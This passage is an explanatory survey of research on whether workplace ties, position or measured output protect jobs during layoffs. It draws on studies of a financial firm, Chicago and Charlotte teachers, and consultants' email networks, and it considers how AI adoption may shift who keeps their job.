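# Job Security, Workplace Ties and Task Performance, and How AI Adoption Changes Who Keeps Their Job

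## What does it mean to say that ties and position protect a job more than output does?

Job security is the likelihood that a person will keep their job. Economists have mostly explained it by workers' productivity and the firm's fortunes. In their account, employers keep the workers who are worth their pay and let more of the others go in bad years. Sociologists who study organisations add that a worker's friendships, rivalries, unit and rank also affect who stays when an employer cuts jobs. This old disagreement now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) is spreading through workplaces. AI tools change how much individual workers produce, but that may not change who keeps their job.

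In economists' simplest rule for dismissals, an employer who has fixed a wage in advance discharges a worker whose marginal product, meaning what that worker adds to the firm's production, is below the wage (Hall 1995). Friendship and rank are not part of the rule. The claim that ties and position protect a job more than output does therefore seems to contradict it, though on one reading the two are compatible.

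### Three versions of the claim

Suppose two clerks work in the same insurance office. One settles 100 claims a week, joined last year and knows few people. The other settles 80, has been there for ten years, and spends part of each day answering questions from three other departments. When the firm has to cut one of them, it keeps the slower clerk.

On the strong version of the claim, output hardly matters, so the slower clerk would have kept the job even at 50 claims a week. On the mixed version, output, ties and position all matter. Ten years' tenure and many acquaintances made up for a gap of 20 claims, but might not have made up for a gap of 50. On the hidden-contribution version, the slower clerk's answers let other people settle more than 20 extra claims a week, a contribution that doesn't appear in individual records, so there was no gap to make up for. A firm that keeps the clerk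 for this reason is following Hall's rule, since marginal product includes whatever a worker adds to other people's work.

Each version requires different data to test. For the strong version, a researcher checks whether people with similar ties and positions but different output lose their jobs at different rates. For the mixed version, the researcher also compares people with the same output but different ties. The hidden-contribution version is the hardest to test because in most datasets it looks exactly like the mixed one. A researcher would have to measure what colleagues produce before and after the connected person leaves, or find a workplace where the records capture nearly everything a worker does.

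The effects of ties and output are also hard to compare. If a firm records output badly, the statistical link between output and job loss will look weaker than it is, and ties and anything else that rises with real productivity will seem to matter more than they do. Firms also tend not to hire very weak candidates, or lose them within months, so the remaining employees may not differ much in output. Finding a stronger link for ties than for output in such data is therefore only weak evidence that ties protect a job more.

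### Embeddedness

Sociologists call being tied in "embeddedness". The modern use of the term goes back to Granovetter's *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), which argued that action is "embedded in concrete, ongoing systems of social relations". Granovetter thought two common views of human behaviour left out the actual people one deals with and one's history with them. In the first, common in economics, people calculate their interests as if they had no relationships. In the second, which he found in some sociology, people simply carry out norms they absorbed long ago. Granovetter (2005) defined embeddedness more briefly as the extent to which economic action depends on things that are non-economic in their content, goals or processes. A crude example would be a manager who leaves a friend's name off a layoff list.

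Granovetter's 1985 article is about trust and cheating in business, and about why some transactions happen inside firms and others between them. It has no data on who loses a job, but two passages make the mixed version plausible, though neither includes measurements. In one, Granovetter doubted that firms promote people mainly for achievement. He said this ideal had "only limited correspondence" to how they really promote, but left the evidence to another paper. In the other, he argued that where many employees stay a long time, they can build dense networks, shared understandings and political coalitions.

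In *Fitting In or Standing Out*, Goldberg, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) took an earlier distinction between structural and cultural embeddedness and measured both using the email of 601 employees at one American technology firm.

Structural embeddedness concerns whom a person knows and whether those contacts know one another. The usual score is network constraint, which the sociologist Ronald Burt devised:

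C(i) = sum over j of [ p(i,j) + sum over q of p(i,q) × p(q,j) ]²

Here p(i,j) is the share of person i's emails that go to colleague j, and the inner sum adds the indirect route through every other contact q who also writes to j. Someone who splits their email evenly between two colleagues who never write to each other scores 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. If each of those colleagues also sends half of their own email to the other, each bracket rises to 0.75 and the score to 1.125. Someone who splits their email evenly among four unconnected colleagues scores 0.25. People with low scores are brokers, who link groups that would otherwise have little contact.

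In this literature, a "structurally embedded" person has a high score and is enclosed in a tight circle. That is close to the opposite of "well connected" in the everyday sense of having acquaintances all over the building. Most earlier studies associate high scores with worse careers, so anyone who claims that ties protect people has to specify which sort of tie.

Cultural embeddedness, or cultural fit, is how closely a person's behaviour matches that of the people around them. Goldberg and colleagues measured it by sorting the words in each email into categories and comparing, month by month, the messages a person sent with those they received. Someone can be well connected without fitting in culturally, or fit in without being well connected.

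Formal position is distinct from both ties and output. Tenure, unit and rank often bring ties, as Granovetter's remark about long-serving staff suggests, but an employer grants and records a person's position, and it can protect someone whom nobody much likes. Position can also reflect output. *Endogenous Wage Rigidity and Layoffs* (Zaloilo, 2025) presents an economic model in which firms hit by a bad year fire the workers who suit their jobs least, and recent hires run the higher risk, so seniority protects people without any favouritism.

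### Output, ratings and contribution

Measured output is what the employer records for an individual, such as revenue billed, sales closed or units made. A performance rating is a score given by a manager. At the firm Goldberg and colleagues studied, ratings ran from 1 (failing to meet expectations) to 4 (exceeding them), and the researchers stress that such scores reflect how other people see an employee. Unmeasured contribution is whatever a worker adds that the records don't show and the rating may not show either, like the slower clerk's answers.

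A manager's opinion of someone may depend on how well the two get on, so if people with low ratings lose their jobs more often, it does not follow that people with low output do. "Underperformer" can mean someone with low measured output or someone with a low rating for their job, and a person may have low output without a low rating.

Even the records of output can depend on relationships. Granovetter retells Melville Dalton's 1959 study of a large chemical plant, where which department was charged for maintenance work depended more on the standing of the department heads than on a strict accounting of time. When head office announced a surprise count of parts, the heads usually had warning and helped one another hide stock. This was one plant a long time ago, and Granovetter conceded that nobody had accounts this detailed for a representative sample of firms. Still, it is a reason not to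 assume that measures of output are neutral.

### Ways of leaving a job

In a layoff, the employer ends a job to cut costs or positions. In a dismissal, the employer ends a person's job because of their conduct or performance. Involuntary exits consist of layoffs and dismissals. A worker who quits chooses to leave, while a redeployed worker stays employed but moves to other work in the same organisation.

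Official US figures do not clearly separate layoffs, firings and redeployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly survey of job turnover counts layoffs and firings for cause in one category. It files a transfer to another location under "other separations" and does not count a transfer within the same location as a separation, so much redeployment is missing from national data. Separate figures on displaced workers cover people who lost jobs because a plant closed or moved, work ran short or the employer abolished their position. Hallock (2009) notes in *Job Loss and the Fraying of the Implicit Employment Contract* that the usual definition also requires three years in the lost job, which excludes the recent hires who may be most at risk.

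The distinction matters for the strong version of the claim because dismissals are, by definition, about performance or conduct. A study that pools them with layoffs will make output look more important than it is in layoffs alone. Quits are also hard to interpret. Hallock notes that it is often hard to say whose decision a departure was, and some people quit because they expect to lose their jobs. Goldberg and colleagues count only involuntary exits as a bad outcome, since a stalled employee who leaves and a star poached by a competitor are both recorded as voluntary leavers.

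### How an employer draws up a layoff list

A large corporate layoff usually starts with a target for savings or headcount, though practice varies. Individual output plays no part at this stage. Hallock collected 5,353 layoff announcements by firms that had been in the Fortune 500 between 1970 and 2007, and a slump in demand was the most common stated reason in every decade. Cost control rose from 6.5% of announcements in the 1970s to 17.1% in the 1990s, then fell to 15.3%. These stated reasons deserve some suspicion. Hallock interviewed 40 senior managers for an earlier study, *Layoffs in Large U.S. Firms from the Perspective of Senior Managers* (2006), and most thought the reasons in the press were true but had some spin on them. "They won't admit poor judgment," one said.

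The savings from cutting managers can be modest. The management scholar Cappelli (2026) calculates that cutting 10,000 managers would save $2 billion but cost $1 billion upfront in severance and similar expenses. He compares this with the $175 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is investing in AI.

Next the employer chooses which sites, units and roles will shrink. Position matters most at this stage. An excellent performer in a unit that is closing will lose their job too, unless someone finds them another post. Ties can also matter in two ways, both of which are inferences. An influential department head may shift the cut onto another department, much as Dalton's heads did with their maintenance bills, and a worker with friends elsewhere in the firm is more likely to hear of a vacancy in time.

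Then somebody has to rank the people in the affected roles. Cutter's *How Big Companies Choose Who Is Laid Off* reports that for corporate staff, department heads often draft the list of names and human resources staff challenge it, which can lead to weeks of argument over performance and skills and several rewrites. A worker's immediate boss may have no say at this stage. In Kaplan's *How Companies Decide Who To Lay Off*, a communications adviser who works with companies says your manager probably isn't in the room. If that is typical, being friends with the boss helps less at this point than being known to the department head. But the people deciding do have the boss's ratings, often written months before.

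Output, ties and position can all count in this ranking, and survey answers give some idea of how much each matters. In *Why Firms Lay Off Workers Instead of Cutting Wages*, Bertheau, Kudlyak and colleagues (2025) report on a 2021 survey that asked 3,013 Danish firms what they had done during the pandemic. Among firms that made permanent layoffs, 64% gave falling sales or financial difficulty as a main reason, 18% named staff whose pay was high relative to their productivity, which is almost exactly how Hall's rule is worded, and 10% named low performers. Firms could choose more than one reason.

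The 10% does not support the strong version. A firm can cut jobs because sales fell and still choose its weakest employees to lay off. Of the firms that had laid people off, 60% agreed that layoffs give better control over who leaves. Among firms with shrinking revenue, 53% agreed that laying off less able employees is more acceptable in bad times. "Less able" is the employer's judgement, though, and may be partly influenced by ties.

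The same survey gives some support to the hidden-contribution version. When asked why they had kept people despite falling revenue, 91% of firms agreed that they wanted to avoid losing skills and knowledge. Keeping teams complete was not an important reason, which is weak evidence against the idea that employers prize how colleagues work together.

Lawyers usually review a layoff list before the people on it are told. In the United States, they check whether it includes disproportionately many older workers, women or members of a racial minority, and they want a documented reason for each choice. A low performance rating is the easiest reason to document, so the review probably gives ratings extra weight. Friendship helps at this stage only if it has already improved the rating. In some countries and under some union contracts, seniority determines much of the layoff order before managers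 have a say.

Feelings may also matter less after the first layoff. Hallock visited a technology company of about 1,000 people in 2001, just after its first layoff, and heard that the chief executive had cried while telling staff. Six months later, with another round starting, the same senior people discussed it in purely economic terms. This is only one company, but if ties protect people partly because managers hate laying them off, that protection may weaken by the second round.

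### Why AI raises the question

AI can affect layoff decisions without changing any individual's output. An employer can set a savings target with its AI spending in mind, or decide that software now does the work of a whole role, in which case strong and weak performers in that role face the same cut. An AI tool that makes one clerk faster than another matters only when the employer ranks individual workers.

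How much AI adoption changes who keeps their job depends on how much output counts. If output hardly counts, AI does little to change weak workers' chances, whether it raises their output or widens the gap between them and stronger workers. If output counts alongside ties and position, AI should change the outcome for some people, mostly those who were already close to the point where they would lose or keep their job. And if AI narrows the differences in output, as a tool that helps weaker workers most would, employers have less to distinguish people by, and ties and tenure could decide more cases than before.

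On the hidden-contribution version, AI adoption could make the connected worker's job less secure. The slower clerk kept the job because colleagues from three departments came with questions. If those colleagues can get good answers from an AI system instead, the clerk's remaining contribution is 80 claims a week. If the questions are mostly about how this particular firm works, and the system has no access to that information, the clerk is about as safe as before.

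## How closely do layoffs and dismissals follow measured performance?

Employers' survey answers are a weak guide to how much individual output counts in deciding who loses their job, since a manager who kept a friend over a better worker is unlikely to say so. Personnel files are more useful, and several researchers have used a firm's or school district's files from before a round of cuts to compare the people who left with those who stayed. Most of these files contain performance ratings, but few contain measures of output.

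### Poor performers and expensive ones

One of these firms is a Fortune 500 manufacturer that restructured several times. *Layoffs in Structural-Historical Perspective* uses its personnel files to test two accounts of how firms choose whom to lay off. In the "trimming the fat" account, firms lay off the least productive people in a given job. In the "broken contract" account, they lay off the highly paid ones. The contract is unwritten, and Hallock describes it as a set of expectations, including that the job is more than payment for today's labour and will probably continue. In one common version, employees accept modest pay when they are young because they expect to earn more later. A firm that lays them off once they become expensive benefits from their earlier low pay and avoids paying the higher wages they expected.

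In the 1980s the manufacturer laid off both highly paid managers and poorly performing ones, while in the 1990s it laid off the poor performers. The change came partly from the firm's growing use of pay-for-performance from the late 1980s onward, and partly from the different institutional contexts in which the restructurings took place. The first explanation makes sense because if pay follows performance, the best-paid managers are mostly good ones, and the firm gains less by cutting them.

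Both patterns fit Hall's rule, because a worker's marginal product can be below their wage if they produce little or if their wage is high. So even an employer who followed the rule exactly would lay off some people with ordinary output, and a researcher who looked only at output would see a weak link between output and layoffs.

### What a low rating does to someone's chances

Elvira and Zatzick (2002) give the most detailed figures on ratings in *Who's Displaced First?*, a study of 8,918 full-time employees at a non-union American financial firm from 1990 to 1993. The firm laid off 807 of them, or 9%, and recorded layoffs separately from dismissals. Supervisors rated everyone from 1 to 5 each year, and only about 4% of staff got a 1 or a 2.

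Performance ratings predicted layoff better than anything else Elvira and Zatzick measured. They compared people in the same business unit and type of job, and adjusted for job level, tenure, age, pay and the previous year's rating. By their coefficients, the odds of layoff (the chance of losing the job divided by the chance of keeping it) were about a third as high for people rated 3 as for people rated 1 or 2, and about a fifth as high for people rated 4. Oddly, people rated 5 were at slightly more risk than people rated 3. Top performers also tend to have bonuses, higher pay and good earlier ratings, which the analysis counts separately, so those factors may capture part of their advantage.

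These odds imply that if staff differed only in their rating and the firm laid off 9% overall, about a quarter of those rated 1 or 2 would have lost their jobs, compared with 6% to 10% of everyone else. But so few people were rated 1 or 2 that roughly nine in ten of those laid off would have had a 3 or better.

For each person laid off, Elvira and Zatzick also looked for a colleague of a different race in the same unit, rank and occupation who had kept their job despite a lower rating or less seniority. Across the ten units, their counts add up to 622 of 785 people (79%) with such a colleague. This is a weak test, because in a large unit someone rated 4 will nearly always have a colleague rated 3 who stayed. But the result does rule out the possibility that the firm simply laid people off in order of rating, lowest first, until it had cut enough.

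At the Dutch aircraft maker Fokker, by comparison, the people in charge tried to keep friendship out of the decisions. Fokker went bankrupt on a Friday in March 1996. Over the weekend, selection teams reviewed the 5,389 permanent workers at three plants, and on Monday the bankruptcy trustees rehired 20% of them. Kriechel and Pfann (2011), in *Workforce Reorganization and the Worker*, report that outside observers sat with each team to keep the choices objective and to stop old-boys' networks from surviving. Workers with better ratings were more likely to be rehired, while years of service made no difference.

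Ratings did not have a large effect, however. A rating one standard deviation better (about the difference between an average worker and one rated above five in six colleagues) cut the odds of layoff by about 19%. If 80% of workers are losing their jobs, that lowers a worker's chance of layoff from 80% to about 76%. The teams also considered qualities such as communication skills and emotional stability, on which Kriechel and Pfann had no direct data, so the effect of ratings probably understates how much the teams' opinion of a worker mattered.

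### Race, and decisions that nobody checks

At the financial firm, layoff risk differed by race even among people with the same rating and similar jobs. The firm laid off 15% of its Black employees, 12% of its Hispanic employees and 8% of both its Asian and white employees. After adjustment for rating, unit, job and tenure, Black employees still had about 1.7 times the odds of being laid off that white employees had, and Hispanic employees about 1.3 times. Differences in rating and position accounted for only about a fifth of the gap between Black and white staff.

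The gaps were smaller in other decisions. Black employees were 17.5% less likely to be promoted than similar white colleagues, their pay rises were about one percentage point smaller, and their ratings averaged 0.16 of a point lower on the five-point scale. Hispanic employees showed no significant gap in any of these. Elvira and Zatzick think the difference comes from oversight. The supervisors' manual had long chapters on promotion, merit pay and evaluation but gave little guidance on choosing people for layoff. The human resources department monitored how hiring and promotion affected minorities, but nobody did this for layoffs, and there was no union to object.

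This is plausible, but oversight did not vary within any one kind of decision, and layoffs differ from promotions in other ways. Kalev's study of 327 firms, discussed later, gives better evidence on the effect of layoff rules. Adjusting for ratings could also hide some unfairness if supervisors marked Black employees down for reasons unrelated to their work. Alternatively, the layoff gap could partly reflect real differences in productivity that ratings miss, since Elvira and Zatzick had no direct measure of output.

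Their theory is that race mattered partly because of workplace ties. People tend to form closer relationships with others like themselves, and 91% of the firm's executives were white, so white employees may have been closer to the people drawing up the layoff list. But the files did not show who supervised whom or who was friends with whom, so this explanation remains a guess.

### Schools, where the files include results

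Schools are useful for studying this question because pupils' standardised tests measure a teacher's output independently of managers' ratings. The usual measure, "value-added", is how much a teacher's pupils gain on the tests compared with what their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict. It covers only some subjects and years, and only the part of teaching that tests pick up.

In 2004 a new union contract let Chicago principals drop any probationary teacher by ticking a box on a computer, with no hearing and almost no paperwork. Jacob (2010), in *Do Principals Fire the Worst Teachers?*, matched these decisions to personnel records for about 24,000 teachers in 588 schools over three years. Principals dropped 9% to 13% of probationary teachers a year. They were about 22 percentage points more likely to drop teachers whose last rating was "satisfactory" than colleagues in the same school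 and year whose last rating was "superior". They were also 11 to 13 points more likely to drop teachers absent more than ten times between September and March than those who were never absent.

The value-added result is stronger evidence because value-added does not depend on the principal's opinion. In the elementary schools where Jacob could calculate it, principals dropped 6.2% of teachers, and a teacher one standard deviation above average was 7.1 percentage points less likely to be dropped than an average teacher. Taken literally, this means principals almost never dropped teachers that good and dropped about 13% of those equally far below average. Controlling for ratings and absences did not change the estimate.

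In high schools, Jacob found no link between value-added and dismissal. This may be because pupils took the test the following autumn and it was not closely tied to what they had been taught. Another result suggests that principals were often responding to real problems with the teachers they dropped. Over half of the dropped teachers found a job at another Chicago school the next year, and their new principals were more likely to drop them than to drop first-year teachers, by 5 percentage points in elementary schools and over 13 in high schools.

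Dismissals in Chicago did not seem to depend only on performance. Principals were about 3 percentage points more likely to drop men than women with similar records, and about 10 points more likely to drop teachers over 50 than those under 29. Jacob cautions that this is not proof of discrimination, since he could not observe qualities such as enthusiasm or skill with children. In any given year, 30% to 40% of schools, including some of the weakest in the city, dropped nobody, even though dropping a teacher took one click. The principals of these schools either thought all their new teachers were worth keeping, doubted they could find better ones, or did not like firing people.

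Principals in Chicago were mostly choosing whom to dismiss. Kraft (2015), in *Teacher Layoffs, Teacher Quality, and Student Achievement*, studied layoffs in the Charlotte-Mecklenburg district of North Carolina, which cut more than 1,000 teachers in 2009 and 2010 to close a budget gap. Most American districts have to lay off the newest teachers first, but Charlotte-Mecklenburg did not, and it included job performance among its criteria. It laid off 58% of teachers whose average rating was below "at standard" and 4% of the rest, so a bad rating mattered even more there than at the financial firm.

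The district did not calculate teachers' value-added, but Kraft did. The teachers the district laid off in 2010 had lower value-added than those it kept, by 0.068 of a standard deviation of pupils' maths results and 0.015 in reading. The gap in principals' ratings was much wider, because ratings and value-added were only weakly correlated (0.27 in maths and 0.19 in reading).

Some good teachers lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their teaching. About 21% of those laid off in 2009 were retired teachers who had returned to work and were drawing both a pension and a salary. They were among the first the district targeted, although their ratings were two-thirds of a standard deviation above average.

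Where a rule sets the order of layoffs by seniority, performance has little effect on who is laid off. Kraft cites a study of teachers in Washington State, which found that those who received layoff notices under seniority rules were no less effective on average than those who did not. He also cites a simulation by Boyd and co-authors (2011), which used New York data to compare the teachers a seniority rule would remove with those a value-added rule would remove. The value-added rule picked less effective teachers and needed fewer layoffs to save the same money, because the newest teachers are paid the least. The simulation compares rules, so it gives little evidence of whom managers lay off when they are free to choose.

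### How much of a rating is about the person rated

Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. Pooled estimates put the correlation between their scores at around 0.5. Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to explain the disagreement using two samples of 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates scored each manager, and the managers also scored themselves. This made it possible to split the variation in scores into parts due to the manager's general performance, their performance on the particular skill, the rater's personal habits, the rater's position (boss, peer or subordinate) and random error.

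The rater's personal habits, such as being generous or harsh, accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one sample and 53% in the other. The rated person's performance accounted for 21% and 25%. These ratings were for managers' development, and people may rate differently when pay or jobs depend on the ratings.

Other psychologists have disputed the split. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* argues that such models understated the effect of the rater's position. On this view, bosses see things that peers don't, so some of what looks like a rater's quirk is a real difference in what they have observed. A later re-analysis of supervisor ratings alone, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability in Supervisor Ratings*, attributed a little over 27% of the variation to the employee's general performance and over 49% to effects related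 to the rater. The exact shares are in dispute, but in both analyses a score depends more on who gave it than on who received it.

Ratings only partly reflect true performance, which weakens the link between output and job loss even if every manager is honest. If 25% of the variation in ratings reflects true performance, the correlation between the two is the square root of that share, or 0.5. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees lays off the 100 with the lowest ratings, and that ratings and true performance both follow a bell curve. About 32 of those 100 would be among the weakest 100 performers, and about 16 would be better than the average employee. The other 68 of the weakest 100 would keep their jobs, even though the example assumes no favoritism.

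A more generous assumption is that two supervisors' ratings differ only through independent error, so everything they agree on is true performance. A correlation of 0.5 between their ratings then implies a correlation of about 0.7 between a single rating and true performance. Even so, only about half of the people laid off would be among the 100 weakest performers.

Noise can also make managers look more consistent than they are. Principals in Chicago both wrote the ratings and decided whom to dismiss, so part of the 22-point gap may reflect principals agreeing with their own earlier opinions, right or wrong. Value-added scores avoid this problem, but they are noisy because classes are small. Jacob corrected for this by splitting each class in two at random, calculating a score from each half, and using one score to correct for chance error in the other. Most studies of layoffs make no such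 correction, so their estimates of how much true performance matters are probably off, though it is hard to say in which direction.

### Which version of the claim fits

Low ratings raised the risk of layoff at the financial firm, at Fokker and in Charlotte, and poor test results raised the risk of dismissal in Chicago's elementary schools. These findings do not fit the strong claim that output hardly matters. Besides the Chicago high schools, the contrary findings include two studies that Jacob mentions in his review of earlier work. Civil service exam scores did not predict firing among postal workers, though such scores are a poor measure of how well somebody does the job, and absenteeism did not predict firing in a study using a national survey.

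The hidden-contribution version is harder to judge, but Kraft's data allow a partial test. He compared the next year's maths results in grades that had lost a teacher with results in other grades at the same school. Results fell by 0.05 to 0.11 of a standard deviation more when the lost teacher was at the 75th percentile of effectiveness than when they were at the 25th. Losing a senior teacher did not clearly lower results more than losing a new one, as it should have if long-serving teachers helped colleagues in the same grade a great deal. The test misses help given to the rest of the school, and a long-serving teacher may not be a well-connected one, so this is only modest evidence against the idea.

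The mixed version fits best, in which both performance and other factors count. But the other factors recorded in these files are race, age, pay, pensions and probation, and none of the researchers could see who knew whom. Some of the weak performers who stayed may have had well-placed friends, while others may have had a lenient boss. Telling these cases apart requires data on people's contacts, preferably along with a measure of output that doesn't depend on a boss's judgment, such as the revenue each person billed.

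## Do personal connections lower the risk of losing a job?

Consultants suit this question well because their firms record how much each of them bills clients for their time. Wu (2013), in *Social Network Effects on Productivity and Job Security*, matched billing records to consultants' messages at a large information technology firm that cut about 8% of its workforce in January 2009. Managers had revenue figures for every consultant, so output was more likely to determine who stayed than it is in most workplaces.

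### Social talk and the 2009 layoffs

The messages came from 8,037 employees who let a research system collect their email, instant messages and calendars from January 2007 to January 2009. In return, they got access to social networking tools. The system stored words in encoded form, so Wu could count words and topics without reading anyone's email. The layoff analysis covers 1,927 of these volunteers, all consultants.

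Wu scored each consultant on network constraint with the formula given earlier, weighting each tie by how often the two people wrote to each other. She used software to sort the words in all the messages into 100 topics, and treated consultants whose messages covered more topics as having more varied information. She measured social talk as the share of a consultant's words that came from a list including "lunch", "coffee", "football" and "baseball". Two employees confirmed that people at the firm often used these words for informal chat.

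Consultants with more social talk in their messages were more likely to keep their jobs, while having more varied information made no detectable difference. For revenue, social talk made no detectable difference, but consultants billed about $190 to $250 more, roughly 2% of the $11,842 average, in months when the variety of topics in their messages was one standard deviation higher. Wu's coefficients come from a draft dated December 2010. The abstract of *Social Network Effects on Productivity and Job Security*, published in 2013, reports the same pattern without figures.

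### Turning the coefficients into risks

Wu used a probit model, which adds up a person's characteristics into a score and uses the bell curve to turn it into a probability. Each coefficient is a change in the score, and its effect in percentage points depends on the person's starting risk. The draft's text mistakenly reads the coefficients as percentages. For example, it describes a coefficient of 0.110 on social talk as an 11% rise in job retention, even though about 95% of the volunteers kept their jobs.

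The firm laid off 5.4% of the volunteers, which corresponds to a score of 1.61. In the model that takes revenue into account, one standard deviation more social talk adds 0.193. For a consultant at average risk, that raises the score to 1.80 and lowers the risk of layoff to about 3.6%. Revenue has a coefficient of 0.116 per unit of its natural logarithm, so doubling what a consultant bills adds 0.116 × 0.693, or 0.08, and lowers the risk from 5.4% to about 4.6%.

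The 5.4% rate is for all the volunteers, and the rate among the consultants may have been different. If we start from the firm-wide rate of 8%, the same calculations give 5.5% for more social talk and 6.9% for doubled revenue.

By these coefficients, a consultant would have to bill about five times as much to get the protection that came with one standard deviation more social talk. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, Wu called social talk "the most significant predictor" of who lost their job, ahead of objective performance. That claim is a bit strong, because both estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the risk of job loss runs from 2.4% to 5.2% with the extra social talk, and from 4.0% to 5.2% with doubled revenue. The comparison also depends on how much billings varied between consultants, which Wu does not report. If some billed ten times as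 much as others, revenue could predict who lost their job about as well as social talk did.

Wu reports that social talk protects people from job loss significantly more than varied information does, but this difference is also less certain than it looks. In the model that includes both, the two coefficients differ by about 0.12, and the standard error of that difference should be about as large unless the two estimates are strongly correlated. Social talk probably helped, and varied information may have helped a little.

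Another of Wu's models lets varied information and social talk interact, and it suggests that the consultants at real risk of a layoff had little of either. Someone one standard deviation below average on both would have had a layoff risk of nearly 15%. The risk was about 2% for someone with plenty of social talk but little varied information, and about 4% for the reverse. Someone high on both was hardly safer than the average consultant, at about 5%. Wu's explanation is that people have limited time, so putting more into one means getting less from the other. The interaction is only just distinguishable from chance, so these four figures are rough.

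### Whether the ties made the difference

Consultants with contacts all over the firm may be better consultants, whom more people want to know. To separate the effect of contacts from that of ability, Wu used the spread of Expertise-Find, a search tool that listed colleagues who knew about a given keyword, often people outside the user's own circle. Employees adopted the tool at different times, and their constraint scores fell in the months afterwards, meaning that their contacts came from more separate groups. If the tool raised revenue only by changing people's contacts, it can serve as what economists call an instrument, and the extra revenue after adoption can be used to estimate the contacts' own effect on revenue.

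Wu measured network diversity as one minus the constraint score. When she compared consultants with one another, those with twice the network diversity billed about $610 more a month. The difference fell to about $510 when she followed the same consultants over time, and to between $90 and $170, depending on the other factors in the model, when she counted only the changes that came with the tool. (The draft says that each 1% of extra diversity went with $886 a month, which is another misreading. The model uses the logarithm of diversity, so 1% is worth about $9.) Most of the apparent value of a diverse network therefore came from the kind of people who have one.

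The instrument is imperfect even for estimating effects on revenue, because a tool that finds the right expert quickly could help a consultant finish a project without permanently changing their network. Wu replies that finding information quickly is much of what a diverse network is for.

Wu's method is weaker for layoffs because people lose a job only once, whereas monthly revenue can be compared before and after adoption. She instead used the number of months since each consultant had signed up for the tool, and she acknowledges that early adopters may differ from late ones in ways she couldn't observe. Her estimates imply that moving from the volunteers' average constraint of 0.53 to 0.25, the score of someone who divides their messages evenly among four unconnected colleagues, would lower the risk of layoff only slightly, from 5.4% to about 4.7%.

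Wu used the tool to isolate the effect of network diversity but could not use it to isolate the effect of social talk on layoffs. The link between social talk and layoffs is a correlation, adjusted for gender, rank, region, division, number of messages and past revenue. When Wu removed differences between people, the estimated effect of networks on revenue shrank by three-quarters or more. The layoff link might also shrink if someone could do the same for it.

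Such a difference might be one of ability, but social talk was not associated with higher billings, so it would have to be an ability that doesn't show up in a consultant's own revenue, such as keeping a team together. Wu leaves open whether such people are worth more to the firm than their billings suggest. She told Knowledge at Wharton that talkative consultants might be good team players or might belong to an "old boys' club".

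Her interviews with managers do suggest a plausible way that friends could help. The managers described meetings at which they discussed people's work as well as their billable hours. Someone was much safer if several people in the room knew of them, or if one person spoke up for them, than if nobody recognised them. Being well connected did not save everyone, though. One interviewee described a colleague who linked several groups on a new project. The firm laid him off, and the project fell apart.

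### Weak points in the data

The volunteers shared their messages in exchange for networking tools, so they were probably more sociable than their colleagues. They were also less likely to lose their jobs. Wu was therefore mostly comparing sociable people with very sociable ones, with few loners in the sample. If loners are most at risk, as her estimates for consultants low on both measures suggest, the study may understate how much ties matter.

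Wu also had no list of the people the firm laid off. She compared the staff directory from shortly after the layoff announcement with the one from just after the layoffs took effect, and counted anyone missing from the second as laid off. A few may have quit, though not many people do that during a severe recession. She left out several regional offices that the firm closed completely, where friends could not have helped anyone keep a job. If the 5.4% layoff rate held among the consultants, the analysis depends on about 100 layoffs.

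The revenue figures are a bigger problem. To avoid mixing up cause and effect, Wu used revenue from at least six months before the layoffs. A manager drawing up a list in January 2009 would surely have cared more about what a consultant had billed the previous autumn and whether they had a project lined up, so the older figures understate how much output counted. They may also overstate the effect of social talk, if sociable consultants were better at finding their next project. But the bias could run the other way, because consultants with no project might have had more time for social messages.

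### Fitting in at a technology firm

The technology firm that Goldberg and colleagues studied had no measure like billed revenue, but its personnel records separated people who quit from people the firm removed. Over about five years, 22.5% of its 601 employees left involuntarily and 14.8% left by choice. The researchers used 10.25 million emails between these employees to calculate each person's network constraint and cultural fit for each month. They then looked at how both related to the risk of involuntary exit.

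They report hazard ratios, which compare one person's risk of losing their job in a given month with that of an otherwise similar colleague. Someone one standard deviation above average in cultural fit had a ratio of 0.45, meaning 45% of the risk. Constraint mattered less. One standard deviation more constraint raised the risk by 41% when cultural fit was left out of the model. With cultural fit included, the increase was 18% and could easily have been due to chance.

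Part of that drop may come from the data. The researchers could score fit only in months when a person exchanged at least 20 emails, so people who left early in a month tended to be missing from that month's comparison. Someone on the way out may also have few contacts left, which tends to mean high constraint, so some of the 41% could reflect a departure that was already under way.

The main finding is that the value of fitting in depends on a person's network. Among brokers (people in the lowest tenth for network constraint), those two standard deviations below average in fit had about ten times the risk of losing their jobs as those two standard deviations above. Among people in the highest tenth, the effect reversed, and those who fitted in very well were more than three times as likely to lose their jobs as those who fitted in badly. The pattern appeared for involuntary exits but not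 for people who quit.

Goldberg and colleagues explain this by trust. A broker brings ideas from one group to another, and colleagues may suspect the broker's motives unless he or she comes across as an insider. In a tight circle, people already trust one another, and a member who thinks and writes exactly like the rest has little new to offer. The researchers acknowledge that they had no data to test this explanation.

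The claim that fitting in can raise the risk of losing a job depends a good deal on the model. One model controls for network centrality, a score for how well connected a person is to other well-connected people. Its coefficients imply that fitting in starts to raise the risk at a constraint score of about 0.32, half a standard deviation above the firm's average. Without that control, the turning point is about 0.56, far above most employees' scores. Fitting in protected most people in both models, but the penalty for fitting in within a tight circle may have applied to very few.

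At this firm, then, as at Wu's, having contacts in many separate groups was weak protection by itself.

Fitting in with colleagues other than the boss also seems to lower the risk of losing a job, perhaps because those colleagues' opinions reach the boss. Goldberg and colleagues had no data on who reported to whom, so they assumed that each person's boss was the colleague one rank up whom they emailed most. When they left out emails with that person, one standard deviation more cultural fit still cut the risk by 38%.

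When a person's fit rose from one year to the next, their chance of a favourable rating also rose. Some of the protection therefore probably comes through ratings. This doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, because Goldberg and colleagues had no measure of work quality apart from other people's opinions. They could not tell whether people who didn't fit in did worse work or their colleagues only thought so. The firm's involuntary exits also include both layoffs and dismissals, and the researchers expect that weak performance caused many of them.

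### The first months in a new job

Low fit could be a result of trouble at work, since an employee who knows their manager is unhappy with them may withdraw and stop writing the way colleagues do. In *Enculturation Trajectories and Individual Attainment*, Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) returned to the same firm's emails to see when the differences first appeared.

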